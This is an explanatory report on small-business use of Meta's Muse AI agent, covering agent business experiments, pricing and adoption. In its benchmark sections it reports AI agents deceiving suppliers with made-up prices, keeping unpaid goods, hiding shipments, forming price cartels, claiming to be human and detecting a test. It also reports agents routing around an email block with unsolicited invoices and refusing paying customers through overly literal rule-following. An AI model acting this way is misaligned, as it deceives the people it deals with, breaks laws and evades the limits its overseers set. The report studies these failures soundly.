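In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) had Muse search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. After Radochia explained what to look for and how to sort the results, the search worked well and replaced about 30 minutes of nightly browsing. Muse also went through an inbox full of press emails and found an important one that Radochia had missed.

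A shop could use Muse in a similar way to look for packaging or secondhand shelving, and should expect to correct the first attempt. But this example covers only one person's week with Muse and includes no count of what Muse missed.

A Muse model took part in one business test, shortly before Meta launched the agent. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs describes giving seven models $300 each, an unlocked Mac mini, a bank account, email and Stripe. It told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. None earned anything from a customer, and the Muse model put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours straight.

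Bottleneck Labs' test is weak evidence about the product because it ran the model in the lab's own software, without Meta's connectors or Sentinel, and the model had to invent a business. The gift shop already has products and customers, and its owner would probably notice within a day if Muse stopped working.

### Project Vend

Project Vend is closer to the gift shop's situation because an AI agent sold real goods to real people. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius lost money, that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

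The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that weekly losses largely stopped and that Claudius opened shops in New York and London. But Claudius still couldn't reliably make a profit on even the most popular items.

Claudius was running on newer models by then (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), but Anthropic had also improved its tools and instructions. Its stock records always showed what it had paid for each item, a figure the gift shop's records might lack for candles. Anthropic also made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. An owner could give Muse a similar rule, such as checking an item's cost before suggesting a discount.

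Anthropic had less success when it gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Cash also made an arithmetic error in one message, which gave a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20 but put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

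We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because so many things changed at once. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Most of the remaining failures were errors of judgment. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An owner who checked only the tone and the sums in the agents' messages might have approved them.

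Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Muse is less exposed to this because it works for the owner instead of serving customers. But it does draft replies to customers, and Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The owner may want to watch for drafts that offer refunds too easily.

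Even the better results depended on people. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a human. Humans also delivered goods, stacked shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers. So Project Vend is decent evidence that an AI agent can handle much of a tiny shop's routine work under close supervision, which is roughly how Meta describes Muse.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

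Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, to give many models the same job. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from one vending machine, which costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

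Newer models usually make more money. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with Claude Fable 5.2's November score from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese video report.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: $35 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
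| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: $5,422 | Claude Fable 5.2: $9,628 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5: $9,235 |

The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. Each score is an average of only five or six runs, and Andon Labs reported a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's score.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with $16,484. That's a good return on $500, but only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could make. No Muse model was in the top ten in September, when the leaderboard had 63 entries.

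Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It recognized the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were tricks. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained so poorly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought the model's caution explained only part of the low score. Still, the model might do better in a real shop, where it would have less reason to suspect that a complaint was fake.

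Models that score well can also behave badly. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and wrote into its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These were deliberate falsehoods by a fairly strict standard. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

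Some models also colluded with competitors or broke agreements with them. In a version of the test where the models run rival vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Real shops that agree on prices with a competitor can face prosecution in the United States and Canada.

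Andon Labs told the models that it would judge them solely on their bank balance. Nothing suggests that Meta gives Muse that instruction, but an owner who asks Muse to raise profit by $500 a month gives it a milder version of the same goal. If Muse drafts an email to the candle supplier that mentions a rival offer of $12 a candle, the owner should ask to see that offer before approving the email.

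### Starting a business with real money

Other models in the Bottleneck Labs test did more harm than the Muse model did by sleeping. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a code-checking service and emailed strangers about it until its email providers blocked it. It then sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 through Stripe, because Stripe would email the recipients itself. Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. Bottleneck Labs stopped both models and voided the invoices.

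Even if the gift shop's owner doesn't let the agent send email, it may still be able to contact customers by creating an invoice, a calendar invitation or a shared document. Sentinel might treat all of these as sending, but it makes sense for the owner to check when setting permissions.

Andon Labs ran a similar experiment from 30 November, with stricter rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The models had bank accounts, websites and advertising, but they couldn't contact strangers to make sales and got no human help. All 15 businesses lost money.

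| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It took a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time. An owner who judges Muse only by how few mistakes it makes could also end up with an agent that follows its instructions but is useless to the business.

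Fable 5.2 made sales but spent too much to get them, a more severe version of the gift shop's advertising problem. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result for each of Fable's five businesses, which lost $1,013 in total. They took in $698, so they spent about $1,711. That is an average of $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. The worst was a service for printing funeral programs at short notice, which took in $338 from two sales and lost $503.

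Three days is very short for a new business, and many human founders would have lost money too. Andon Labs didn't have people do the same job for comparison, although Faisal notes that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The figures also leave out the cost of running the models, so the real losses were larger.

Physical shops run by AI have had mixed results. Andon Labs opened a store called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. In August, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the AI manager had decided to fire an employee. By September, an SFGate article linked by Slashdot described the store as having no customers and losing money fast. A café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona was in charge of the lease and the budget, seems to have started better.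 But *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) appeared only about two weeks after the café opened, when many customers may have come out of curiosity.

### Office work and general scores

For an established shop, Muse mostly does office work such as analysis, planning and email, so tests of office work may be a better guide than tests of starting a business. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The first round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

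A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a big improvement if the two rounds are comparable, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. A growth plan for the gift shop could likewise bury the one suggestion that matters among ten reasonable ones. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so Muse probably can't reliably judge whether its plan is better than the accountant's.

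In another test, 18 models had to follow an organization's rules as circumstances changed during simulated nine-hour workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first, completing 69.6% of the days, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 55.4%. Thirteen models completed fewer than 20%. The top two ranked in the opposite order in the vending simulation, so doing well at one kind of business work doesn't guarantee doing well at another.

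That makes it hard to infer much from general scores. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis published scores of 44 for Muse Wonder and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from a range of tests. The 21-point gap probably means that Fable 5.2 is the more capable model overall, but it doesn't mean that Muse does about two-thirds as much useful work for a shop.

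A general index can't measure whether the shop's records are complete, whether a connector fetches the right ones, or whether the agent asks for approval at the right time. A weaker model with access to the gift shop's costs could easily give better pricing advice than a stronger one without that access. The score of 44 is also for Muse Wonder, while Muse launched on an older model.

### Advice for stronger and weaker businesses

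*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, studied whether AI helps businesses do better, which the tests above don't measure. In this randomized trial, some small-business owners in Kenya got an AI adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

The researchers found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seemed to come from which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

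Reasonable advice could hurt a business. Suppose the adviser suggests a 10% discount to attract customers. The gift shop makes $6 on a $20 candle. At $18 it would make only $4, so it would have to sell 50% more candles to earn the same profit. A shop with higher margins could afford the discount more easily.

Current models are far better than GPT-4, and Muse can look up the cost of the candle, which the Kenyan adviser had only if the owner typed it in. Muse can also carry out some of its suggestions. This may help owners who never get around to acting on good advice, but it would also let owners with poor judgment act on bad ideas faster. A trial of Muse should report results for struggling and successful shops separately, because an average effect near zero could hide harm to the shops that most need help.

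### Twenty steps in a row

Most business jobs take many steps, and a small error rate at each step can add up to a large one for the whole job. Suppose Muse has to reconcile a month of supplier bills in 20 steps, gets each step right 98% of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that the whole job is right is:

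0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about one job in three would contain a mistake, even though each step looks reliable. To complete 95% of jobs without a mistake, Muse would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

Checks and retries can help a lot, depending on where they come and what kind of mistake they have to catch. The table is based on a hypothetical check that catches 80% of mistakes, never raises a false alarm, and leads to one retry.

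| How Muse checks the work | Chance that the whole job is right |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 67% |
| One check at the end, then start again if it finds a mistake | 85% |
| A check after every step, then repeat that step | 92% |
| A check after every step, but half the mistakes it catches happen again on the retry | 78% |

Checking each step works better than checking only at the end because, when something goes wrong, Muse has to redo one step instead of all 20. Every extra step is also another chance to make a mistake.

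The last row is probably the most realistic. If Muse misreads a smudged invoice, rereading it may fix the error, but if Muse wrongly treats the shop's prices as including tax, it will make the same mistake again. A check by the same model may also repeat that mistake, much as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's blind spots. Comparing Muse's total with the bank statement is a better check because the bank's figure doesn't depend on Muse's reasoning.

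The calculation is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. If Muse drafts 20 separate emails and one is bad, the other 19 are still fine. Models can also often recover from mistakes. In the vending simulation, a model can order too many crisps and still finish the year with a profit. Each model exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages over the year, so if a single mistake ended the run, hardly any model with 98% reliability would get through the first month.

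It is too optimistic for steps that Muse can't safely repeat. Suppose Muse pays the candle supplier's $7,000 bill through a website and the confirmation page fails to load. If Muse treats the payment as failed and retries, the shop may pay twice and run out of money for wages. Before trying again, Muse should check the bank account for the first payment. If it isn't there yet, the owner should call the supplier or the bank.

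## Price, uptake and competing products

The full cost of Muse is any subscription fee plus the value of the time the owner spends checking its work. For many shops, that time will be worth more than the fee.

### Free and paid plans

Muse is free for most uses, Pogorelec reported at the small-business launch. Meta's first announcement gave no prices for heavier use, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, but Axios reported on launch day that Meta had two paid plans, at $20 and $100 a month. TechRepublic reports that these are called Power and Maximum, and that Meta expects most people to stay on the free plan. Every plan includes the business skills and connectors, and Foroudian found no separate price for them.

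The paid plans come with more tokens, the small units of text Meta uses to measure and limit use of Muse. Foroudian puts the weekly limits at about 500 million and 3 billion tokens. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) gives the same figures, citing TechCrunch. These figures come from the press rather than a Meta price list, so buyers may want to check the limit in the app before paying.

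| Plan | Price per month | Tokens per week | Time it must save per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | Limited, but no reported figure | None |
| Power | $20 | About 500 million | 40 minutes |
| Maximum | $100 | About 3 billion | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The last column assumes that an hour of the owner's time is worth $30.

The Power plan's 500 million tokens a week equal several hundred million words, far more than any shop would write, but an agent can use them quickly because the model may reread much of the task at every step. If a job takes 50 steps and the model reads 100,000 tokens at each, the job uses five million tokens, and the plan covers 100 such jobs a week. It's unclear whether Meta counts reread text in full. Owners can most easily find out whether the free plan is enough by using it and seeing whether they reach its limit.

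Paid subscribers also get at least one extra feature. Since November, Muse has been able to phone US businesses, but only for paid subscribers. The gift shop could have it call 30 hotels to ask who buys their toiletries. But Owen notes that many businesses hang up on AI callers, and a hotel that hangs up on Muse may be less friendly when the owner calls. TechCrunch's report doesn't explain how calls count toward the token limit.

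Foroudian writes that Muse has no team license and that each person typically needs their own subscription for full access. Three Power subscriptions for the gift shop's owner, bookkeeper and assistant would cost $60 a month. Sharing one login would be cheaper, but the assistant could then read the owner's email and approve the owner's payments.

### Forty minutes a month

The break-even time for the Power plan is:

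$20 ÷ $30 per hour = ⅔ of an hour, or 40 minutes

The time saved has to be counted after subtracting the time spent checking Muse's work. If Muse saves the owner two hours of typing a month but the drafts take 90 minutes to check, the net saving is 30 minutes. That time is worth $15, so the owner loses $5 on the plan.

In the earlier email example, the gift shop's owner saved more than 20 minutes a day after checking the drafts and skimming the other messages. Two days of that saving would cover the Power plan's $20 monthly price. But if the free plan can handle the same email, the owner gains nothing by paying for Power, so Power's value depends on how much more time it saves than the free plan. Suppose the free allowance runs out every Thursday night and the shop is also open on Friday and Saturday. Power would then save about 160 more minutes over four weeks, worth $80, which is well above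 its price.

Mistakes raise the break-even point. One error a year that costs $500 averages about $42 a month, so Muse would have to save another 83 minutes a month to offset it. If setting up the connectors takes three hours, that adds $90 of the owner's time, equal to the price of four and a half months of Power.

The $30 is also a guess. Someone who works 65 hours a week, like the grocer in Meta's announcement, might value a free evening at much more, while an owner with quiet afternoons might value the time at much less.

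### Meta One and the Enterprise Platform

Meta also sells Meta One, a subscription that is easy to confuse with the Muse plans. It adds features to Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp and costs $2.99 to $499 a month, according to Bell (2026), *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*.

Meta's guide to the Meta One plans doesn't list Muse among the benefits. The extra AI use it describes is mainly for making images and videos and, for businesses, for the Meta Business Agent's replies to customers. The plan names are easy to confuse, because the top business tier of Meta One is called Max and the top Muse plan is called Maximum. An owner who buys Max to use Muse more could get 30 terabytes of storage and more customer replies without any additional use of Muse.

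Meta One's Advanced plan lets the owner give four other people access to an Instagram account without sharing the password, and the Max plan raises that to 30. This applies to Instagram, so it doesn't help owners share Muse. Meta One is still in limited testing, so some owners won't be able to buy it.

The Meta Enterprise Platform is for a different group of customers, companies that want to build their own software. Meta sells them access to its models, its programming tool Muse Code and other services. Zuckerberg described the platform on Meta's earnings call of 21 October, which 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) published in a shortened Chinese translation. A company that makes a booking system might use the platform, but a gift shop has no reason to.

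On the same call, Zuckerberg said that owners who want to grow a business with Muse, and companies that want to use it at work, could also pay for subscriptions. He may have meant the existing plans or a future business plan with shared billing and controls for staff, which would suit a shop with five employees much better than five personal accounts.

### Ten million accounts

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by the October call, six weeks after launch. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million, use it on any given day.

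Zuckerberg also told analysts that "this is more than twice the level that Threads started at". In the Chinese translation, the comparison is about retention, meaning how many people keep using the product. Osmonbekov's article puts the quote after the number of accounts, which makes it look like a comparison of sign-ups. That can't be right, because Threads, Meta's rival to X, passed 100 million sign-ups within five days of launching in 2023. A lead in retention is also more encouraging for Meta than a lead in sign-ups would be, since many people try a free app once and never open it again.

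None of these figures is a count of businesses. If 1% of the accounts belonged to people who use Muse for a small firm, that would be 100,000 firms, and if 10% did, it would be a million. Meta doesn't appear to have published anything that would show which estimate is closer. Hutchinson reported that in October Meta gave examples of common requests from businesses, but these show what some owners ask, not how many owners use Muse. The call also came only three weeks after the small-business launch.

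Shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of users do something related to it, and the average purchase, including travel, is over $200. Purchase volumes in the first week were high enough that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits. Many people also connect their email and calendars, which is closer to what a business needs. But so far, Muse seems to be more popular for shopping than for managing a business.

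### What Meta earns from a small shop

Meta wants new revenue from small firms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026). It depends heavily on advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, about 98% of the $64.6 billion total that Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

A subscription would earn Meta much less than regular advertising. The gift shop would pay $240 a year for Power, but $3,600 a year for ads if it ran its $300 campaign every month. Meta could therefore give the shop Muse for free and still earn far more than the subscription price if using Muse led the owner to keep advertising.

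Meta also plans to charge a shop a fee when a customer's Muse helps to complete a purchase there, whether or not the shop's owner uses Muse. Osmonbekov gives no rate. If it were 5%, the shop would pay $3 on a $60 gift box and keep $21 of its $24 gross profit. That is a good deal if Muse found the customer, but not if the customer was going to buy the box anyway. The shop could also pay Meta twice for one order, once for ads and once for the sale. In the earlier example, ads cost $30 per order, so the shop lost $6 on each box. The fee would increase that loss to $9.

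Zuckerberg said Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and that he expects Muse to earn more than that per user over time. Since most people will use Muse for free, much of that money would have to come from businesses.

Meta is also working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. If the standard is widely adopted, a customer might buy a candle without seeing the gift shop's website. Osmonbekov points out that this could bring customers to businesses but would also give Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven, because some businesses will be wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers.

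Muse could also become hard to leave. After a year, it might know the shop's suppliers, prices and habits, and have a custom connector for the shop's booking system. If teaching all this to another agent took ten hours, switching would cost $300 of the owner's time, the price of 15 months of Power, so a rival would have to be much better to justify the switch. The shop's records would be less of a problem, because they stay in Shopify and QuickBooks. Keeping the instructions for Muse in an ordinary document, such as "the soap maker can supply at most 350 bars a month", would also make switching easier, because the owner could paste them into a different agent.

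Meta could also gain data for its ads. It promises to keep Muse's data out of its ad systems, but Zuckerberg also said in the translated call that people can connect Muse to Meta's other apps to make content and ads more personal. Owners who care about that promise may want to check what the connection shares before turning it on.

### What Muse costs to run

Zuckerberg acknowledged on the call that Muse uses a huge amount of computing power. He expects Meta to use that power more than ten times as efficiently within a year, and thinks Muse could be very profitable within several years. Until then, Meta's existing business will pay for the growth.

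Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centers and other equipment in the third quarter, and its free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment) was minus $2.1 billion. Most of that equipment also serves Meta's other products, so these figures don't show what Muse costs Meta.

A tenfold drop in computing costs could turn a loss on a $20 monthly plan into a profit. If a subscriber used $50 of computing a month, Meta would lose $30, but at a tenth of the cost it would make $15. These figures are hypothetical, since Meta hasn't given a cost per user, but a company that expects such a drop might accept losses now.

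The main risk for owners is that the improvement comes late and Meta cuts the free allowance or raises prices. This would be a much bigger problem for a shop that has let its bookkeeper go because of Muse than for one that uses Muse to draft emails, which could go back to writing them itself.

### Other agents for small firms

Muse competes with general assistants and with AI tools inside the software that shops already use. Prices and features change often, so the 2025 prices below are only a rough guide for someone choosing now.

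| Product | What it suits | Main source of records | Monthly price in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Research, analysis, writing | Apps the user connects | Free, $20 for one person, or $30 per person for a business |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Analysis, documents, writing | Apps the user connects, including Shopify | Free, $20 for one person, or $30 per person for a team |
| Gemini in Workspace (Google) | Email, documents, spreadsheets | Gmail, Drive and Calendar | Included in business plans, such as one at $14 per person |
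| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | Email, spreadsheets, meetings | Outlook, Excel and Teams | $21 per person, on top of a Microsoft 365 plan |
| QuickBooks agents (Intuit) | Sorting transactions, chasing invoices | The firm's books | Included in QuickBooks, depending on the plan |
| Sidekick (Shopify) | Sales reports, discounts, product pages | The online shop | Included in Shopify plans |

The gift shop already pays for Shopify and QuickBooks, so it makes sense to try their tools first. If the owner has entered the cost of each candle and bar of soap in Shopify, Sidekick has most of the data required to work out which made more profit. The QuickBooks tools are a natural place to look for unusual expenses. The owner can use both without giving another company access to the records.

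Muse is more useful for questions that involve several services, such as whether ads made a profit after the cost of the goods. But ChatGPT and Claude can also combine services, and Meta's Ads AI Connectors give both access to a business's ad account, so Muse's access to Meta's advertising data isn't much of an advantage. Its free plan and its availability in WhatsApp, which many owners already have open all day, are probably bigger advantages.

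For a shop with staff, the business plans may be worth the higher price. ChatGPT's business plan cost $90 a month for three people in 2025, compared with $60 for three Muse Power plans. For the extra $30, the owner could manage everyone's accounts in one place, a feature VentureBeat's reporter couldn't find in Muse's launch documents.

Intuit and Shopify are both Meta's partners and its competitors. Muse needs their records to be useful to a shop. If either company kept its best features for its own agent, Muse would get worse, and an owner who relied on it would have little say.

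### Do small firms want an agent?

Many small firms already use AI, but estimates of how many vary with what surveys ask. In a 2025 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, 58% of small businesses said they used generative AI, up from 40% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau asked firms of all sizes whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and just under 10% said they did in August 2025.

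Both figures could be about right. A shopkeeper who asks ChatGPT to word a reply to a customer uses generative AI, but might reasonably tell the Census Bureau that the shop doesn't use AI to produce anything. The figures are also more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

Neither survey asked whether owners wanted an agent with access to their books, email and ad budget. An owner who lets AI polish an email may not want it to send one. A better measure of need would be how many owners still use Muse for their business six months after connecting their accounts. Nobody could have measured that by early December, when Muse for Small Business was only about two months old.
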